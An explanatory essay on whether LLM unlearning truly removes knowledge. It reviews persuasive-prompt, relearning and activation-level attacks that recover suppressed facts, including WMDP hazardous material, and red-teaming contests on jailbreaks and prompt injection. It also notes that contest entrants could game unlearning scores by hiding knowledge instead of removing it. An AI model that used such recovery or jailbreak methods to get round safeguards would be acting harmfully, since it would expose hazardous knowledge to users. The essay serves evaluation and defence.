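In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether persuasive prompts could defeat unlearning methods that do well on TOFU. Microsoft Research publicised their results in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* in November 2026.

The researchers trained a small open language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then used four methods to make copies of the model forget two of those authors, who account for 40 questions. A second language model wrote attack prompts in eight styles and revised the ones that failed. A third model compared each reply with the correct answer and scored the leakage from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

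| Method | What it does | Forget quality | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPO (negative preference optimisation) | Penalises the forgotten answers | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | Does the same with a simpler formula | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Disrupts internal activity on the forgotten topic | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

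TOFU's "forget quality" score measures how closely an edited model matches one that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. The model edited with SimNPO scores almost perfectly, but the attacks succeeded nearly as often against it as against the unedited model.

A high forget quality score is weaker evidence than it looks, because forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test. A value near 1 means that the test found no sign of a difference between the two models, and with only 40 questions it could easily miss one. Another method in the study, which changes the prompt but not the weights, scored 0.266 with 40 questions and about 0.001 with 400. Forgetting more authors may be harder, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, but a larger test is also more likely to detect a difference of the same size.

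The attack success rates have problems too, because the automatic scoring can be wrong. One researcher checked ten replies by hand and disagreed with the automatic verdict on three. The scoring had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one genuine leak, which fell just short of the threshold. In one of the wrong answers, which got a leakage score of 0.739, the model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer.

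Gupta and colleagues defend the scores by showing that the scores closely track word overlap with the correct answers. But the wrong answer about the parents shares 11 of the correct answer's 14 words, in the same order, so it would wrongly score high on word overlap too. Revising prompts until one succeeds also makes false alarms more likely, because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. A real attacker would have no judge with access to the correct answer to signal when to stop.

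The study reports no attack on a model that had never learned the two authors. In its main example of a leak, the model gave Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the surname. Measuring forget quality already requires a comparison model that never learned these authors, so trying the same prompts on it would not have taken much extra work.

However, some of the leaks can't be guesses. One edited model correctly named the French literary prize that the same author had supposedly won. Another reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how the other author's parents had influenced his writing. Some of the knowledge therefore survived, but the success rates do not show how much.

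Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 33 of 1,116 replies, or about 3%. Word overlap was the only measure of these leaks, so the comparison with the English results is weak. In German, all four methods leaked on exactly 10% of questions, which suggests a few answers may be easy to guess or happen to overlap with the reference text.

### A few training examples can restore a score

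Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that training a model on ten unrelated examples could recover most of the hazardous abilities that unlearning was supposed to have removed. They also got persuasive prompts to work by applying them carefully, although earlier researchers had reported the same prompts as ineffective against unlearning.

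Feng and colleagues report that, in one of these experiments, RMU reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After further training on five examples from the retain set, the model scored 62.4%, regaining about 94% of the lost accuracy.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took more care to separate recovering old knowledge from teaching new knowledge, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. They had an attacker train a model on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. They then tested the model on other supposedly removed facts of the same kind, which nobody could work out from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

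The text used for further training also matters. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve methods and found that their weaknesses differed substantially between further training on the forgotten subject and on something else. A method that passes one of these tests may still fail the other.

### Does the test recover knowledge or teach it?

Feng and colleagues accept that many edited models fail recovery tests, but they doubt that failure always means the model still had the knowledge. Some tests may teach the model the answers, some results depend on the form of the question, and some questions contain accidental clues.

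Feng and colleagues looked for accidental clues in TOFU by turning it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and training Phi-1.5, a small language model, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it could not have already learned about the invented authors. Training still significantly improved its accuracy on questions left out of the training. Feng and colleagues conclude that the questions contain patterns that carry over from one author to another. The dataset has ten questions about each author, so this conclusion assumes that no author appeared in both the training and the test questions.

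Testers can use a control model, one not previously trained on the facts, to tell whether they are recovering removed knowledge or teaching it anew. Suppose a developer edits a model to remove facts about 200 invented people. Testers train it on facts about 100 of them, then ask four-option questions about the other 100. They give the control model the same training and questions. The table shows two possible results.

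| Model | Before training | After training | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited model | 26% | 60% | 34 points |
| Control, if the questions contain clues | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| Control, if they contain almost none | 25% | 28% | 3 points |

The edited model's rise to 60% is evidence that unlearning failed only if the control rises much less. If the control reaches 55%, the training accounts for about 30 of the 34 points. Both models may have learned that the longest option is usually right, or how to guess birthplaces from surnames. If the control reaches only 28%, about 31 points probably come from knowledge that the editing left behind.

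The control should match the edited model in everything except the removed knowledge. If editing has damaged the model, it may learn more slowly than an undamaged control, which would make the comparison understate how much knowledge remains.

A control is easy to make for invented facts but much harder for hazardous biology, because that knowledge comes from a vast amount of ordinary text and retraining is expensive. Deeb and Roger's approach is the best substitute. It uses facts that don't imply one another, so a model can't learn one directly from another. Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5 is a reason to check this with a control where possible, because questions about unrelated facts can still share clues.

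Prompts can also carry information into a model. Łucki and colleagues used a computer search to find a string of 100 text pieces that raised an edited model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55% when placed before a question. Such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, since each piece is one of about 32,000 possibilities. Feng and colleagues calculate that storing the correct answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions would take about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain all of those answers.

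That calculation shows only what would fit. The search used fewer than ten questions, which could not by themselves supply the answers to hundreds of others. But it was also designed to make the edited model's internal activity resemble the original model's, so information could have come from the original.

Feng and colleagues tested this possibility with another model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained a copy until it had memorised the biology questions, used the copy to search for a string, and gave the string to the ordinary version. The ordinary version's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had not been through unlearning and so had no removed knowledge to recover. The string may have carried answers over from the copy, or it may have made the ordinary version better at choosing answer letters. Testing the string on unrelated multiple-choice questions would help to distinguish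 these explanations.

How much knowledge appears recoverable depends heavily on the form of the answer. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, a search string gave 53.9% accuracy when the model chose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Writing an answer is harder, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the letter score alone would have exaggerated what an attacker could get. In another test, they searched for short strings that would make a model give the right answer. When the models had to write the answer, such strings were harder to find after RMU but easier to find after NPO.

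The same problem affects the experiment with five training examples. Feng and colleagues found that further training restored the letter scores more than the scores based on the text of each answer, especially for NPO. Five examples cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, but they might restore the model's tendency to choose a sensible letter.

This would weaken the claim that the hazardous knowledge came back, but it wouldn't support the claim that unlearning had removed it. If a model can regain its letter score without regaining any knowledge, the original fall in that score did not show that the model had lost knowledge.

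Feng and colleagues' objections apply least to Thaker and colleagues' reworded questions, which involve no further training or optimised strings, and most to long training on questions similar to those in the test. Each result from a method between these extremes needs a control, and Gupta and colleagues' study would have been much stronger with one.

### Evidence from inside the model

Examining a model's internals is another way to tell whether knowledge was recovered or newly taught. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They report that most of the unlearning methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

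新智元 reports that some of the 23 edited models scored close to 25%, about the level of guessing, when they chose a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the options. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the correct option the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

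Some of those questions are probably easy to guess from their wording, so a model without the knowledge might also rank the right option first more than a quarter of the time. Other researchers found less hiding of this kind. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that the format of edited models' answers generally did not hide knowledge, although RMU's results varied markedly with the format.

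Shone and Dunlap's experiments on the models' internal activity are more persuasive. Unlearning had shifted this activity in a consistent direction whenever a model processed a cybersecurity question. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap removed only that shift. The models then ranked the correct option first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. Removing a single direction can hardly teach a model hundreds of facts, so most of the knowledge must already have been there.

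In several other models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers the model's top-ranked answers again. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and each of these models has about 460,000. A few dozen is about 0.01% of the total, so these neurons probably could not hold all the restored answers, although returning them to their earlier state does copy something from the original model.

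The methods hid the knowledge in two ways. Some made cybersecurity text trigger a disruption in the model's calculations, which Shone and Dunlap compare to a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary letter test belonged to this group. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, let the model compute the answer but suppressed it shortly before the output. They did this by strengthening, typically by 3 to 50 times, neurons that were already active for all kinds of text.

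Someone who can only send prompts cannot make these changes, so hiding knowledge or filtering out a trigger protects a model much better while its weights are private.

### Have contest winners faced these tests?

Kleiman and colleagues, and also Cadet and colleagues, tried membership inference attacks on leading NeurIPS entries, with mixed results. These are direct evidence about traces of the training data in image classifiers.

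The experiments described here with persuasive prompts, further training or access to internal activity tested methods from the research literature, such as RMU, NPO and gradient ascent, rather than contest-winning entries. NPO and gradient ascent were also among SemEval's baselines, but AILS-NTUA's winning entry was a different program. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about contest winners.

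SemEval entrants could probably have scored just as well by hiding knowledge as by removing it. The score did not reward resistance to further training, and several well-known methods that looked successful on ordinary questions later turned out to be hiding knowledge.

The concern that removed knowledge can be recovered is weaker for the NeurIPS entries that reset much of the network. The Sebastian method keeps only 1% of the original weights, so it probably leaves an attacker less to recover than a method that suppresses answers near the output. To check this, researchers could give the edited model and a retrained one the same brief training on some of the forgotten faces, then test both on the rest.

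A recovery test may not be possible for Anti-BAD. AIST_ICT won with the answers it submitted, and unless its program also produced repaired weights, there is no edited model to attack.

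## Contest designs that make gaming harder

None of the unlearning and backdoor contests held from 2023 to 2026 paid outsiders to recover what the winner had removed. Such an attack round would be the most direct way to find hidden knowledge, but it is expensive. Cheaper rule changes can first expose an overfitted method, a badly damaged model or a faulty metric.

### New forget sets and new models for the final

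Testing on a fresh forget set exposes methods that work only for the people in the public one. The NeurIPS organisers drew a fresh set for their final ranking but kept the same face collection and network, so the contest did not reveal that its winning method, Fanchuan, would do badly on handwriting. Anti-BAD's organisers also replaced the backdoored models. An unlearning contest could likewise replace its models by training several new ones on different data, then running each finalist's code on all of them without letting finalists adjust the settings.

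ZJUKLAB's membership score fell from almost perfect on SemEval's public documents to nearly zero on the private ones, so results can depend heavily on whether the test documents are private.

In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed to entries on 30 November 2026, entrants wrote programs to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly. The organisers scored each submission on a new sample of up to 1,000 recorded answers that they had never released, so repeated submissions revealed little about particular questions. But because submissions were tested on different questions, some differences in score came from the sample.

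Fresh draws take much more computing in an unlearning contest, because under the NeurIPS procedure every new forget set needs another 512 retrained models. Organisers with a limited budget would probably do better to keep one public forget set, limit submissions, and save the computing time for several new settings at the end. If organisers run the code themselves, they also spare entrants the expense. NeurIPS asked organisers of its 2026 competitions to set limits or provide standard computing environments so that poorly funded groups could compete.

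### Attacks that stay secret until the contest ends

Entrants who know the test prompts can train a model to resist only those prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which examined 12 published defences for language models, found that this can happen even if nobody means to cheat. The original papers mostly reported that almost no attacks succeeded, often because they had used a fixed collection of known prompts. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, over 90% succeeded against most of the defences. One defence, which trains a model on examples of attacks, let through 2% of the attacks on a public test but 96% of the adapted ones.

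Organisers should tell entrants what kind of attacker to expect, such as someone with the weights and an hour of computing time, but keep the actual attacks secret until the ranking is final. While the attacks are secret, entrants cannot point out mistakes in them. Publishing the attacks afterwards lets outsiders check the scores and try the same attacks on later methods, but the organisers then need new attacks for the next contest.

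### Utility as a condition of entry

Requiring a minimum level of utility keeps badly damaged models out of the ranking. SemEval's organisers set a minimum for the larger model, but it was too low to exclude seriously damaged models.

A limit on utility loss is useful even when a contest scores entries with a harmonic mean. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, using the harmonic mean of measures of forgetting, privacy and utility. RMU came second with 0.52, just behind SimNPO with 0.53, although the model it produced had lost 39% of its original utility. A rule excluding any model that lost more than 20% would have disqualified it.

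Organisers should measure any loss of ability against a retrained reference where they have one, because real removal can make a model worse at some things. They should also test written answers as well as multiple choice, since ZJUKLAB's rows of sixes barely affected its MMLU score. Dorna and colleagues include a classifier that detects gibberish in answers about the forget set, which would probably have caught the rows of sixes.

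Any utility threshold will exclude some honest entries that fall just below it. It also gives entrants a reason to reduce utility as far as the threshold allows, so it should be set close to the reference's utility.

### Counting the people for whom removal failed

Under the NeurIPS formula, a method that fails completely for 80 out of 100 people can score higher (0.20) than one that gets the same middling result for everyone (0.125).

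Suppose the organisers instead averaged the forgetting quality for all hundred people with the forgetting quality for the ten with the worst results. The first method would score about (0.20 + 0)/2 = 0.10 and the second would score (0.125 + 0.125)/2 = 0.125, which would reverse their order.

Scoring the worst tenth should separate methods better than scoring the single worst photograph, although some photographs were hard for every method. The NeurIPS organisers considered using the single worst photograph and rejected it. The ten people who look worst in a noisy measurement are partly just unlucky, so their scores exaggerate the failure. Organisers can avoid this by using half of the edited models to choose the worst tenth and the other half to score them, which takes more computation but no new theory.

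### Running the code and opening the model

An organiser who runs an entrant's code can check that it edits the model, finishes in time and works without outside help. Stanford AIMS blocked all internet traffic from the submitted programs except calls to five companies' AI models. Its rules provide for a manual review of the leading entries and require the top ten teams to publish their code to appear in the final ranking. That requirement may discourage some companies from entering. Running entrants' code can also take considerable work, as SemEval's organisers found.

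Organisers who run the code also get the edited weights, which they can test for hidden knowledge. They could try both of Shone and Dunlap's techniques on every finalist, removing the shift in its internal activity and returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state. A method designed to defeat these two checks might still hide knowledge in some other way.

The organisers of the Genμ Challenge planned to break ties in favour of entries that changed the weights less. This may help preserve a model's other abilities, but it is a poor rule for a contest about removal. A method that hid knowledge by changing a few dozen neurons would win a tie against the Sebastian method, which reset nearly all the weights.

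### Testing the metric before testing the entrants

Organisers can check whether a metric detects knowledge by trying it on models whose knowledge they control. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics this way on more than 450 versions of small language models, which they have made public.

Dorna and colleagues began with 60 versions of Llama-3.2 1B, an open model from Meta. Thirty had learned the facts that models are meant to forget in the TOFU benchmark, some from question-and-answer pairs and others from biographies or reworded text. The other thirty had trained on similar material without those facts. They call a metric faithful if it gives higher scores to the models with the knowledge. They measure this by the AUC, which here is the chance that a model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it.

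They then took about 400 models edited by eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that had not forgotten, according to that metric. The remaining models looked like successes, and two further tests checked whether they were.

One test was quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory. It cannot teach a model anything, so if the metric finds more knowledge afterwards, it probably missed some before. The other test trained both the edited model and a retrained reference on the forget set. If the edited model's score rises faster, it probably had a head start. The formulas are

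quantisation robustness = min(1, score before / score after)

relearning robustness = min(1, reference's rise / edited model's rise).

The paper's labels for "before" and "after" would invert the first fraction, but only the version used here penalises a rise, which is the stated aim. If the reference's score rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and the edited model's rises from 0.10 to 0.70, relearning robustness is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. Robustness is the harmonic mean of the two test scores, and the overall result is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

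| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction Strength | How little of the true answer the model needs before it completes the rest exactly | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorisation | Share of the answer's words the model predicts correctly, one at a time | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | How strongly the model prefers a true answer to a similar false one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
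| ROUGE | Overlap between the model's answer and the true one | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (LOSS) | Whether the model finds forgotten text more probable than unseen text | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction Strength did best overall. If a model can complete a twenty-word answer after seeing the first five words, its Extraction Strength is 0.75. ROUGE, the kind of measure SemEval used for its regurgitation test, ranked a model without the knowledge above one with it about a fifth of the time. Membership inference separated the two groups of models well, but its results changed after quantisation. This is a serious weakness for a contest like SemEval's, where a membership inference attack decided first place.

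With thirty models in each group, small differences in faithfulness, such as 0.92 versus 0.95, could easily be chance. All the results come from a single benchmark and a small model, and none of the sixty test models was built to fool a metric. Contest entrants could win prizes by fooling one, so organisers should add a group of models that retain the facts but don't reveal them, for example because they refuse to answer. Dorna and colleagues also expect that testers will need such adversarial models as metrics improve.

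The whole scoring formula needs the same test as its parts. When Dorna and colleagues scored a retrained reference, which represents perfect removal, it got 1.00 for privacy and 0.99 for utility but only 0.31 for forgetting, and 0.58 overall. A model with 0.60 for forgetting, 0.80 for privacy and 1.00 for utility would score 0.77 and beat the reference. An entrant could therefore gain by making a model forget more than it should. The ranking also changed greatly depending on how the measures were combined. Before a contest opens, the organisers should score a retrained reference, the unedited model and a random network, and change the formula if the reference doesn't come first.

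### Attack prompts in the Genμ score

Genμ's organisers included resistance to attack in the score. They calculated the harmonic mean of five accuracies, measured on direct prompts for the removed concept, unrelated concepts, closely related concepts, indirect prompts and adversarial prompts. A model with accuracies of 0.95 on four of these and 0.30 on adversarial prompts would score 0.66, compared with 0.82 under an ordinary average.

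Indirect prompts describe a concept without naming it. According to *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept removal in image generators, tests often use only prompts that contain the concept's name, such as "a photo of a dog". A model could pass such a test by ignoring the word "dog" and still draw a dog when asked for a furry pet that barks.

Genμ's organisers gave entrants the prompts behind every leaderboard measure, so a model could learn to resist those attacks. In the online stage, models faced only prompts for the removed concepts, so a model that drew only noise could have done well. A committee tested retained and related concepts in a later review, which would have caught such a model and could also have used new attacks.

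The contest has not shown whether any of these measures worked. Its website says the winners will be announced "tentatively soon", and the abstract by Thakral and colleagues does not name a winning team. U&Me Workshop's *The Genμ Challenge @ U&Me 2025 Workshop* says the three best teams could become co-authors of the results paper, but only if they beat the baseline.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), a separate study of image generators, tested seven unlearning methods, and none was best on every measure. Its 2025 supplement reports that a model edited with ESD, a method that Genμ's organisers cite as state of the art, produced unsafe images for 34% of ordinary prompts and 48% of attacks, compared with 65% and 80% for the unedited model. The attacks raised both models' rates by a similar amount, so the increase alone doesn't show that ESD had hidden unsafe content rather than removed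 it. ESD's 34% rate on ordinary prompts is stronger evidence against the method.

### What paid attackers find

People can adapt their attacks to a model's answers, which a fixed list of attacks cannot do. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants broke every one, while an automated search broke 69% and a fixed attack broke none. A company that tested only with the fixed attack would therefore have thought all its defences were sound. The comparison somewhat favours the participants because it counts a success by any one of several hundred people.

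The 12 defences were designed to stop a model from misbehaving under jailbreaks, in which a user persuades it to break its rules, or prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in material that it reads. None was designed to remove knowledge. If knowledge is really gone from a model, no prompt can bring it back unless the prompt supplies the answer. An attack round can therefore help distinguish removal from a guardrail.

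Prize contests can also attract many attempts for a modest sum. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, awarded $171,800 in a month-long contest in 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 unnamed models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025), so the prizes came to about ten cents per attempt and $2.80 per success.

A later contest on prompt injection offered $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and that every model failed at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives success rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. If attempts were independent, a test of 100 attacks on the most resistant model would find no failures about 61% of the time.

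Attacks that work on one model often work on others. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's results, Zou put the share at 15% to 50%. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports a similar pattern from a contest that set attacking programs against defending ones on 21 unseen scenarios. Many of the 1,433 winning attacks shared forms of persuasion that worked in quite different settings. Organisers of an unlearning contest should therefore try every successful attack on all the other finalists, which takes little effort and makes the comparison fairer.

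Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week until 2 November. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, quotes the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, as saying that models have become substantially more robust since 2024. In the first contest, clever participants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Attacks now require more technical skill, and fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them. Fredrikson's company sells this kind of testing, but reporting a shortage of attackers does not obviously help it make sales. An unlearning contest would have to compete for the same people, and some of its attacks would require training models.

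### Objections to an attack round

Some organisers will worry that publishing attacks that recover dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous. Nasr and colleagues defend publishing their own attacks, arguing that secrecy would leave developers trusting defences that don't work. That is a good argument for publishing attacks on published defences, but it is weaker when a successful attack produces instructions for making a weapon.

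As a compromise, the organisers of the $40,000 contest gave each company the attacks on its own models, gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes that test AI, and released only part of it to the public. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. A contest on hazardous knowledge could also be private and publish only the success rates, but outsiders would then have to trust the organisers. Most research would do better to use invented facts, which are harmless if they leak.

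Invented facts also make a retrained reference practical for a large language model, because organisers need to repeat only the short stage of training that taught the facts. TOFU already works this way. But facts taught in a short final stage may be easier to remove than chemistry absorbed from millions of documents. For knowledge like the chemistry, organisers can at least use Deeb and Roger's test with unrelated facts.

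A model that survives the attack round may only have faced weak attackers. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for similar attempts is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a better attack could still work every time. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Organisers should therefore publish the number of attackers, their access and their budget with the result. They can also include the unedited model among the targets, without telling attackers which one it is. If the attackers cannot extract the facts even from that model, their failure on the others is very weak evidence that the facts were removed.

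### A worked contest plan

Suppose a contest asks entrants to remove personal data from small language models. For each model, the organisers invent 1,000 people, give each person a biography and a random six-digit membership number, and train the model on this data. Entrants then have to make the model forget 100 of the people.

A specialist contest like this will probably attract a field closer in size to SemEval's than to NeurIPS's. Ramakrishna and colleagues report over 100 submissions from more than 30 institutions for the SemEval contest, while Triantafillou and colleagues count 1,338 individuals in the NeurIPS contest.

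| Stage | Length | What happens | Example numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metric check | Before launch | Organisers test their metrics and formula on models they made themselves | 20 models with the facts, 20 without, 10 that hide them |
| Public round | 10 weeks | Organisers run entrants' code on one model and one forget set | 30 teams, 2 submissions a week each, 600 runs |
| Final | 2 weeks | The same code edits new models with new forget sets, with no changes allowed | 10 teams, 3 models, 2 forget sets per model, 5 runs each, 300 edited models |
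| Attack round | 4 weeks | Paid attackers try to recover the membership numbers | 5 finalists, 40 attack teams, $40,000 |

The final also needs 30 retrained references, five for each combination of model and forget set. These and the 50 models for the metric check bring the total to 980 runs. At 15 minutes each, the turnaround Dorna and colleagues give for a model with a billion weights, the runs would take 245 hours on one graphics card. Scoring and failed programs would add to that time. A launch in June would leave October free for checking the code, which fits the schedule NeurIPS recommended for its 2026 contests.

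To enter the ranking, a model must keep at least 95% of the retrained reference's advantage over guessing on a general knowledge test, and at least 95% of the reference's accuracy on written questions. The organisers then compare the edited and retrained models' Extraction Strength for each forgotten person. A gap in either direction counts against the entry, so forgetting too much is also penalised. The score is the average of the mean gap for all 100 people and the mean gap for the ten people with the largest gaps, and lower is better. Team A, with mean gaps of 0.04 and 0.30, scores 0.17. Team B, with 0.06 and 0.12, scores 0.09 and ranks higher.

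In the attack round, forty teams test seven unnamed models: the five finalists' models, a retrained reference and the unedited model. Each team may send 500 prompts to each model, which allows 140,000 prompts across all teams, and then submits one answer per person per model. The organisers know the true numbers but give no feedback. If all forty teams guessed at random, they would find any of a given model's 100 numbers in only about one contest in 250. If teams recover several numbers from the retrained reference, the numbers must contain some accidental pattern, and the organisers should discount correct answers for those same numbers on the other models.

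The prompt attacks account for $28,000 of the prize money, or 20 cents per prompt, which is more than the earlier contests paid. The other $12,000 goes to attackers who use the weights. They submit programs that may train a model for up to four hours on the numbers of 50 forgotten people. The organisers run each program on every finalist's model and on the retrained reference, then ask each model for the other 50 numbers.

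An entry must survive the attacks to win, but the attack results don't count towards its average score. It fails if any attack recovers the numbers of more than 5% of the people it tests, after subtracting those recovered from the reference. Suppose attackers using prompts get 22 of the 100 numbers from Team B's model but only three from Team C's. The programs that use the weights recover one of the other 50 from Team C's model. Team B's entry fails, so Team C wins despite its worse score. Beside Team C's name, the organisers publish the three leaked numbers, the one recovered through the weights and the attackers' budget.
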